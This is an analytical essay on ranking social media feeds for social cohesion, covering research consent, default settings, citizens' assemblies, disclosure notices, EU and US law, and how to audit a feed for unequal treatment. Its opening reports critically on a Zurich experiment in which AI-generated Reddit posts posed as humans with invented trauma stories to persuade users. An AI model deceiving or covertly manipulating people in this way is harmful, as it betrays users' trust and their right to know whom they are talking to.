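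Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by the study. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks minimal and said that blocking publication would be disproportionate. Reddit then announced legal demands, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers apologised, abandoned publication and stopped using the data. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. SWI swissinfo.ch reports that a data protection official was also concerned about the apparent profiling of users.

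In their defence, the researchers told the forum that people behave differently when they have agreed to be in a study than when they don't know anyone is trying to persuade them, and that malicious users of AI won't ask for consent (Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). This is a real scientific problem, and it explains why they couldn't warn each person before each comment, but it doesn't explain why they couldn't ask the moderators for permission.

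The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst set out the usual conditions for research without prior consent in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The risk must be no greater than in daily life, the question must be impossible to answer any other way, and the knowledge must be worth it. Researchers must tell participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. To study a community, they must also get permission from whoever is responsible for it, as they would from a school.

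The Zurich study failed at least two of these standards. It lacked the moderators' permission, and Hurst thought the invented trauma probably took it out of the low-risk category. The moderators had cooperated with other researchers but said they would have refused this study, which is a reason to change it or run it elsewhere.

The permission matters because the project, though meant to reduce polarization, put at risk a forum that was one of the few places where strangers already argued politely. Sarah Gilbert, a Cornell researcher, asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to humans there. Users who never received an AI reply could also lose that trust, and the consent of those who did receive one wouldn't cover that loss.

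Gilbert and two colleagues called the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, but as the title suggests, they didn't want such research to stop. Some researchers still experiment on users without consent. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes one such experiment, in which accounts gave awards to Reddit users. Some accounts were openly bots and others posed as humans. The researchers plan to explain the experiment in one public post when the study appears. Giving someone an award is far milder than telling them a false story of abuse, but users who miss the post will never learn that they took part.

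### Agreeing to an unknown change

Two of the feed experiments show that researchers can get consent without revealing everything. All participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge gave informed consent, but Stray and colleagues did not tell them which ranking they had. In the Bluesky experiment, the researchers told participants how long the study would last and that they might or might not notice a difference in their feed. They also promised full details at the end, along with the code and the option to keep the feed (*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*).

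These participants had agreed that some information would be withheld from them for a fixed time. The Zurich team could have done something similar by recruiting volunteers to debate online for three months and warning them that some of their opponents might be AI. The warning would have made the volunteers more suspicious, but of every kind of argument, so the researchers could still have compared one kind with another.

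People who give such consent may not understand what they are agreeing to. Stray and colleagues explained the payments in several places, but many participants were still confused about when they would get their money. They probably understood even less about how a ranking might affect their opinions.

Volunteers also can't consent on behalf of the people whose posts they see. The extension recorded 196 million items from participants' feeds, and most of the people who wrote them hadn't agreed to anything. Fewer than 7,000 people had the new rankings, so hardly any author would have noticed a loss of reach. A platform that changes the feed for everyone can't use that excuse. Once it has finished testing, it also no longer needs to hide from users how their feeds are ranked.

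### Four arrangements for permanent use

A platform can offer a cohesion ranking only to users who opt in. Alternatively, it can make the ranking the default, tell everyone and make it easy to opt out. It can also let users choose among feeds supplied by other organisations, or give everyone the new ranking with no alternative.

Opt-in gives the clearest consent from users, but few may take it up, because most people leave settings alone. In an online experiment from 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% remained donors when they had to opt out, and 79% said yes when the question had no default.

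The evidence on feeds is thinner. Among the Americans who completed Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, 24% had been using the chronological feed beforehand, even though the platform favoured the algorithmic one. That is more than one might expect for an optional setting, but the participants had volunteered for a study of social media, and X displayed the choice prominently, whereas few users would search a menu for a "bridging" option.

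Opt-in may also miss the users whose hostility matters most. People who enjoy political fights have little reason to ask for a calmer feed, and some will suspect censorship. No experiment described here has measured how many would decline, so the numbers in this example are invented. A platform has 1,000 users, 100 of them very hostile, and its new ranking halves the chance that a reader sees an insult. If users have to opt in, 5% of the hostile users and 25% of the others choose the new ranking. If it is the default, 60% of the hostile users and 90% of the others keep it.

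| Arrangement | Users with the new ranking | Hostile users with it | Views an insult loses if everyone is in its audience | Views it loses if only hostile users are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 230 | 5 | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Default with an exit | 870 | 60 | 43.5% | 30% |
| No choice | 1,000 | 100 | 50% | 50% |

If users have to opt in to a ranking that favors social cohesion, a politician who writes for a hostile audience loses almost nothing by continuing to insult people. Making the ranking the default takes away much of the reward for insults and still lets anyone opt out. Removing the opt-out would do little more to change the incentives of authors with a broad audience. It would mainly affect people who have already opted out, and they aren't all hostile. A reporter covering extremism or a campaigner following police misconduct may have good reasons to want the old feed.

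The default is therefore the best of these arrangements for readers, provided people know about it. Meta's 2024 limit on political recommendations came with a setting too, but many users found out about it late. A platform should announce the change in the app beforehand, say which posts will move up or down, offer the old ranking with one tap, and remember each user's choice. Better still, it could show both feeds and ask people to pick, with neither preselected. The organ donor result suggests that asking people to pick need not reduce uptake much when most of them like the idea, but nobody knows whether most people like ranking for social cohesion.

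### Choosing among feeds from different providers

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues proposed in 2021 that platforms let outside companies do the ranking, an arrangement known as middleware. A church, a newspaper or a university could then offer a feed, and no single owner would decide what everyone sees. Bluesky already works somewhat like this, with thousands of custom feeds.

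Ovadya would like to choose his own feed but doubts that giving users this choice would do much for democracy. Users would have more control, but politicians and journalists could still win an audience by provoking the people who choose provocative feeds. Fukuyama and colleagues admit that choice might divide Americans further, but consider the concentrated power of platforms a greater danger. Ovadya suggests allowing any feed that meets a minimum standard for bridging, much as companies may sell any car that is reasonably safe.

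A minimum standard for bridging is harder to agree on than a safety standard for cars. Engineers can test whether brakes work, and drivers of every party want them to. But people disagree about how far a feed should demote an angry post, and a minimum standard takes this most disputed decision away from individual users and requires someone to make it for everyone.

### Letting the public decide

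Ovadya proposes making that decision through platform democracy. A platform would hand the question to a citizens' assembly, a group selected to represent the people affected. Members would hear from experts and interested groups, discuss the options and decide. He points to assemblies on nuclear policy in South Korea and climate change in France. He wants neutral organisations to run the platforms' assemblies, with governments and civil society groups helping to convene them.

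An assembly is the only arrangement considered so far that can include authors and people who don't use the platform. But Ovadya doesn't think platforms should wait for one before introducing bridging. He argues that nobody voted for engagement-based ranking either, so it is no more legitimate as a starting point. That is true, but people have built audiences and businesses under the current rules, and an abrupt change harms them. A platform could start with a provisional default and set a date by which an assembly must confirm or reject it.

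In December 2022 Meta held a community forum, designed with Stanford University, in which more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed how to handle bullying in virtual reality. Meta chose the question and remained free to ignore the answers. A company can learn what informed users think from such a forum, but the forum can't authorise much if the company never asks about its most profitable decisions. A forum on cohesion ranking would need the power to reject the proposed ranking.

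Even a well-run assembly can authorise something unjust. Suppose 100 residents meet to decide how the town's network should treat posts about the police, and ten of them belong to the minority that officers search most often. Someone proposes ranking all "inflammatory" posts lower. If the proposal needs 80 votes, it can pass even if all ten minority members oppose it. The other 90 may sincerely want a calmer town, and they lose little when they stop seeing complaints about searches they never experience.

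The organisers could require a majority among the ten as well. That would protect the complaints, but if every group had such a veto, a group that regularly threatened its neighbours could block a rule against threats. A better arrangement would limit what any majority can decide. The assembly could choose how far to push down insults and threats, whoever writes them, but not whether to reduce the reach of a subject or of accusations against officials. The platform would have to publish how often it had pushed down posts about police searches, so that residents could tell whether a rule about insults was also pushing down complaints.

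### Letting communities set their own weights

*Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving much of the decision to communities instead of one assembly. A community might be a religious group that people join or a cluster of users with similar attitudes, and most people would belong to several. The feed would promote posts that bridge divisions within a community and give each part of the community a fair share of attention. Labels would show where a post has broad support and where it divides people. Communities and individuals could pay subscriptions to give more weight to the posts they value, which would make platforms less dependent on advertising.

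Balancing directly addresses the minority's problem because it gives people who are searched by the police some space in the feed whether or not others approve. Under bridging alone, a post about the searches needs approval from people who would rather not hear about them.

Payment could take that space away again. Suppose, as a simplification, that each community's share of attention matches its share of payments. If 900 residents pay $2 a month each and the 100 minority residents can afford only $1, the minority gets about 5% of the attention despite being 10% of the population. Weyl and colleagues propose subsidies for underserved and emerging communities, and $1 a month for each minority resident would raise the minority's share to 10%. But whoever awards the subsidies has to decide which groups count as communities. A protest often begins before its supporters have a name or know how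 many they are, so they may be hard to recognise as a community when they most need attention.

Bluesky's custom feeds work better at this early stage. Twenty residents can start a feed about police searches without money or anyone's permission, and the majority can't vote it down. But other residents don't have to look at it, and if most choose calm feeds, the protest may reach only people who already agree. A town could combine the two approaches by letting residents build feeds and reserving a few places in the default feed for posts that are gaining support in any one neighbourhood, even if the rest of the town dislikes them.

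## Disclosing and auditing the ranking goal

People can't properly consent to a ranking, or vote on it, without knowing what it does. In the town arguing about its police, Dana needs to know why her feed has changed and how to change it back. Omar needs to know why fewer people see his posts. An auditor needs to check whether the platform has told them both the truth.

### What to disclose

| Item | What everyone should be able to see | What an auditor also needs |
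|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the platform wants to change, such as insults or dislike between camps | Internal documents giving the reasons |
| Signals | What raises or lowers a post | Weights and cut-offs |
| Groups modelled | Whether the software infers users' politics, and which groups it uses | How often it puts people in the wrong group |
| What moves down | The kinds of posts, with borderline examples | A random sample of lowered posts |
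| Measured effects | Benefits and harms, with the size of the test | The data, including outcomes that got worse |
| AI model and prompt | Version, instructions and a dated list of changes | The means to run old and new versions on the same posts |
| Way out | How to switch the ranking off or appeal | How many people tried, and what happened |

Of the items a platform might disclose, the ranking goal is the easiest to disguise. *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity* reports that Facebook at one point ranked for "meaningful social interactions" and YouTube for watch time, and that most such measures count some form of engagement. Someone who knew only the name of Facebook's measure might have thought it rewarded friendly conversation. A platform should therefore explain what its measure counts as well as naming it.

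The same essay points out that "the algorithm" is really several pieces of software, including a main ranking model and separate models for jobs such as moderation. A platform could publish a harmless-looking ranking formula and still push down posts about police searches in another part of the software, so the disclosure has to cover everything that affects a post's reach.

The platform should announce a change of model separately because a new model can score posts differently even with the same prompt. Before switching, it could run both models on 1,000 sample posts. If 60 posts were treated differently and 45 of those were about the police, the platform should tell residents before the new model goes live.

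### A sample notice

Here is a notice for an imaginary feed on the town's network. The figures and the model's name are invented.

> We rank posts to make arguments here less bitter, not to change your views. We raise posts that give reasons or ask sincere questions and lower insults and threats, whoever writes them. We don't lower posts for their topic or for criticizing officials. An AI model, Arbor 3, scores the text, and we don't infer anyone's politics. In a three-month test on 20,000 users, dislike between camps fell by 1.5 points out of 100. We found no change in support for violence. Posts about police searches reached 8% fewer people, which we are trying to fix. We wrongly lower about 6% of civil posts, and authors can appeal. You can read the AI's instructions, recent changes and our latest audit. You can leave this ranking by tapping "Newest first".

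Omar needs the two sentences about harm most, because he learns from them that the drop in his audience may be the platform's mistake. A company's lawyers would probably want to cut those sentences. Omar also needs the appeal, because the button helps only Dana.

### Whether openness helps people game the score

The notice might help authors who want to keep insulting people in ways the model misses. But they could learn a lot without it by posting 20 versions of a message and comparing how many people see each one. Unlike Omar, professional propagandists have time for that, so keeping the basic rules secret probably hurts honest authors more than propagandists.

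Exact details are more dangerous to publish. If posts lose reach when their hostility score is above 0.70, anyone with the prompt, the cut-off and a copy of the model can reword an insult until it scores 0.69. But a prompt can also contain a political judgement. Stray and colleagues' prompt, for example, treated a lack of social trust as a sign of conspiracy thinking. The prompt is therefore worth publishing, while the cut-offs and the methods for catching fake accounts are better given only to auditors. Community Notes publishes far more than this, but it also has a public record of ratings that outsiders can check.

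European law already allows a similar split. Large platforms may remove material from their public reports if publishing it would create serious security weaknesses, but they must send regulators the full version and explain the cuts. This makes the public dependent on the regulators. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that the effect of Europe's transparency rules will depend on how well oversight bodies use them.

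### Whether influence still works once announced

The best evidence comes from experiments on defaults, the options people get if they do nothing. In 2015 George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical directive about their medical care at the end of life, with one option already selected. They told some people about the default beforehand and others afterwards, and let them revise their answers. The default still influenced their choices. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues got a similar result in 2018 with a pre-set donation to climate protection. The default still had an effect when they told people that it might influence them, explained the default's purpose, or did both.

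Disclosure does not always make messages less persuasive. A 2003 meta-analysis by Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn found that people generally resist a message more if they are warned that it will try to persuade them. However, in a 2025 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues with 1,601 Americans, policy messages were about as persuasive when labeled as AI-written as when unlabeled. The results may differ because the labels disclosed who wrote the messages, not that they were meant to persuade.

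*The Transparency Trap* (2026) tested paragraphs with AI disclaimers, some of which also used urgency, authority or popularity to persuade. Participants reported that the disclaimers influenced them about as much with these cues as without them, and the cues did not increase trust. The participants were highly educated and technically literate, and they judged paragraphs, not feeds, so the study is weak evidence of how a notice would affect Dana.

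Moving insults down a feed seems more like a default setting than a message, because Dana still doesn't see the insult even if she knows the platform has moved it. Adding posts to challenge her stereotypes is closer to persuasion, and a label explaining the purpose might make her resist. The feed experiments offer some reassurance, since Stray and colleagues' participants knew that researchers might change their feeds, though they didn't know the particular ranking.

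No published experiment seems to have given two groups the same cohesion ranking and explained it to only one. If the ranking reduced the thermometer gap by 1.5 points and disclosure halved that effect, the experiment would have to detect a difference of 0.75 points. That would take about 34,000 people in each group, assuming a single survey and answers that vary as much as Stray and colleagues found. A large platform could easily run such a test. If the effect disappeared once people understood the ranking, the platform should change the ranking rather than hide the explanation.

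### What the Digital Services Act requires

The main EU law on feeds is the *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022). It requires platforms, except small companies, to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions (Article 27). They must name the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance. According to *DSA decoded 10*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, they don't have to describe every parameter. A platform could probably comply without publishing its weights, its prompt or any measurements of its feed's effects.

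Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties once the European Commission designates them:

- They must assess systemic risks every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks (Article 34). The risks include harm to civic discourse, elections, free expression and non-discrimination.
- They must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, which may include testing and changing the recommender (Article 35).
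- They must pay for an independent audit every year (Article 37).
- They must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling (Article 38).
- They must give regulators the data needed to check compliance, and give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks (Article 40).

Under this law, a platform could present a cohesion ranking as a way to reduce a risk to civic discourse, but it would also have to assess whether the ranking harms free expression or discriminates against anyone.

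Choosing the profiling-free feed doesn't guarantee that a user avoids cohesion ranking. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Software can rank insults lower for every reader without using any reader's personal data, so the profiling-free feed could keep that rule. Dana could get a feed that doesn't use her history but still ranks Omar's posts lower. A ranking that infers which political side a user is on would be much harder to keep.

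Authors have a bigger gap in their protection. If a platform demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms, it has to tell the author why and let them complain. These rights don't apply if the post is allowed but ranks low because it is angry. A platform that wants to rank for cohesion could extend them voluntarily, at least to authors whose posts repeatedly lose reach.

The reporting rules have similar limits. Large platforms must publish accuracy figures for automated moderation in each official EU language. These figures might show that a classifier works worse in Dutch than in French, but not that it works worse for one dialect or political side. In these rules, moderation means dealing with illegal or prohibited posts, so the figures may also leave out a model that lowers the ranking of permitted posts.

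In an emergency, the Commission can require large platforms to act against a serious threat to public security or health. The platform chooses the specific measures. The Commission must publish its decision and limit it to three months, with an extension of up to three more. These limits are much clearer than those Facebook set for itself in 2020.

### Enforcement up to late 2026

By early November 2026, the European Commission had issued three fines under the DSA, according to its *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, and in 2026 it fined two online marketplaces, Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million).

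In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) explains that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping and had not properly examined its own service, including whether its recommender amplified illegal products. By the same reasoning, a platform shouldn't be able to justify a new feed ranking in Poland just by citing experiments on Americans.

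Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) report in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that X's fine included €40 million for failures on researchers' access to data. X had interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly, handled applications badly and limited how much data researchers could get. It has now promised free access to public data and will stop using its terms to ban eligible researchers from collecting that data automatically.

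The Commission accepted X's plan in July 2026 and gave the company six months to carry it out. But the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures (European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026)). Public data would not be enough for a full audit of X's feed, since a researcher can see a post but not the score X gave it.

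Regulators have begun to examine ranking software. In January 2026 the European Commission extended its investigation of X's recommender to cover the switch to a Grok-based system, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. In November it preliminarily found that TikTok's feed breaks the DSA by drawing users into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, such as ones about sadness or body image (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). TikTok can still contest the finding.

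None of the three fines was for making political groups more hostile to each other. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, treats the investigation into sexualised images of children made with Grok as a test of the law. She asks what people can expect when the harm is more contested if regulators can't act effectively in this case. Hostility in a feed is a more contested harm, and any remedy for it is also more contested.

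Users have also enforced the DSA through ordinary courts. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed after they had switched away. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice permanent and easy to find. It treated the automatic reset as a prohibited "dark pattern", an interface that undermines users' choices (KienhuisLegal's *National application of the DSA in dispute against Meta*).

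Meta made the changes for Dutch users in January 2026, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). In March the appeal court raised the maximum penalty for non-compliance from €5 million to €10 million (Digital Watch, *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds*). The order covers only the Netherlands, but the same reasoning would apply to a cohesion feed that kept undoing Dana's switch to "Newest first".

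### Whether the AI Act's ban could reach a feed

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) has several conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
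3. As a result, they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has no exemption for feeds, so it could apply to one in principle. A feed that openly ranks insults lower should not breach it, since it is hard to see how missing an insult impairs anyone's decision or causes significant harm. Secretly hiding posts about the police budget before a vote is harder to judge. It could well impair residents' ability to decide, but a regulator would still have to show that the method was manipulative and that significant harm was likely. A feed that times political posts to users' moods would come closest to using a manipulative method.

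The Act doesn't require the company to have intended the harm. But because of its harm threshold, the Act won't cover much of what Susser and colleagues or Klenk would call manipulation. Passing this legal test therefore shows very little about whether a ranking respects its users.

### Ranking as protected speech in the United States

American law starts from the platform's right to free speech. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms could moderate and rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover. But the majority said that a platform engages in protected expression when it arranges other people's posts in a feed according to its own standards. A state can't override those choices just to produce a balance of opinions it prefers.

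The Court did not decide whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards of their own. Cohesion ranking may therefore have stronger protection than pure engagement-based ranking, because a rule against insults is clearly a content standard. That protection would also make it hard for a state to force a platform to adopt such a rule.

Treating a feed as the platform's own speech can also expose the platform to lawsuits. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression. A law that shields platforms from liability for other people's posts therefore did not block a lawsuit over a dangerous "challenge" that TikTok had recommended to a child who died.

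States have had more success with feeds for children. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand for the time being, partly because whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works.

The legality of compulsory disclosure is less certain. California had required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, and the state later agreed not to enforce it. Also in 2024, Minnesota passed a law requiring platforms to explain how their ranking assesses quality and to describe experiments on 1,000 or more users. These disclosures are closer to what an auditor of a cohesion feed would want,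 but the law could face similar objections. An American platform can still publish the sample notice voluntarily.

The government may also be able to influence a feed through its owner. *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity* warns that the Supreme Court's 2025 decision upholding the law to ban TikTok or force its sale might allow extensive state control over platforms if courts apply it broadly. A new owner might then adopt a ranking rule that the government can't impose directly.

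### How to audit for unequal treatment

An audit of the town's feed could work like this.

1. Take a random sample of all posts, including ones the software left alone. Add extra posts from small groups, because a minority that writes 5% of posts would supply only about 100 in a sample of 2,000.
2. Ask people from both camps to rate how civil each post is, without showing them the author or the software's score.
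3. Among the posts they consider civil, compare how often the software lowers those from each political side, in each dialect and on each topic. Do the same for insults that it misses.
4. Compare reach before and after the change, using a randomly chosen group of users who keep the old ranking.
5. Publish the results, including failures, with a date for fixing them.

The comparison group in step 4 matters because views also change with the news. Suppose posts about police searches got 10,000 views a week before the new ranking and 7,000 afterwards, a fall of 30%. If views per person also fell by 20% among users with the old ranking, the platform should have expected 8,000 views without the change. The new ranking therefore probably caused only the drop from 8,000 to 7,000, a loss of about 12.5%.

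In step 3, an average error rate can hide a large difference between groups. In the sample notice, the platform admits that it wrongly lowers 6% of civil posts. That overall rate would be the same if supporters of more patrols wrote 60% of the civil posts and had 4% of them wrongly lowered, while supporters of an oversight board wrote the other 40% and had 9% wrongly lowered.

The auditor should first check whether chance could explain the gap. With 1,000 civil posts from each camp, the software lowers 40 from one and 90 from the other. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 7, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. With only 100 posts from each camp and the same rates, the interval would run from about −2 to 12, and the auditor would need more data.

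Topic might explain the whole gap. Suppose the software lowers 3% of civil posts on everyday subjects and 12% of those about policing, whoever writes them. If policing is the subject of one in nine posts from the first camp and two in three from the second, the overall rates are exactly 4% and 9%. The gap would be hard to defend even though the platform treats both camps alike on each topic, because the posts are civil and the platform promised in its notice that topic wouldn't count against them. The mistake would also affect the camp with the grievance most.

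The platform would have a better defence if a rule unrelated to opinions explained the gap. For example, if 55 of the second camp's 90 lowered posts, and 5 of the first camp's 40, came from accounts that had exceeded a daily posting limit, 35 would remain in each camp. The platform could defend the gap if it had a good reason for the limit and applied it to everyone, though it would have to add the limit to its notice. The raters might also have missed coded threats in some of the lowered posts, in which case the posts weren't equally civil.

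If the gap remains among posts on the same topic from people who post equally often, the software is probably reacting to one camp's dialect or slogans. This is unfair even if the platform didn't intend it. Retraining the classifier or weakening the penalty, then checking that the software still catches insults from both sides, would be a better fix than giving that camp a more lenient cut-off. A separate cut-off would be quick to introduce, but the software would have to infer each author's politics and might treat two identical posts differently.

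If the council votes on the oversight board in March, the platform should suspend the faulty penalty and publish the 4% and 9% figures before the vote, even if it has not finished the repair.
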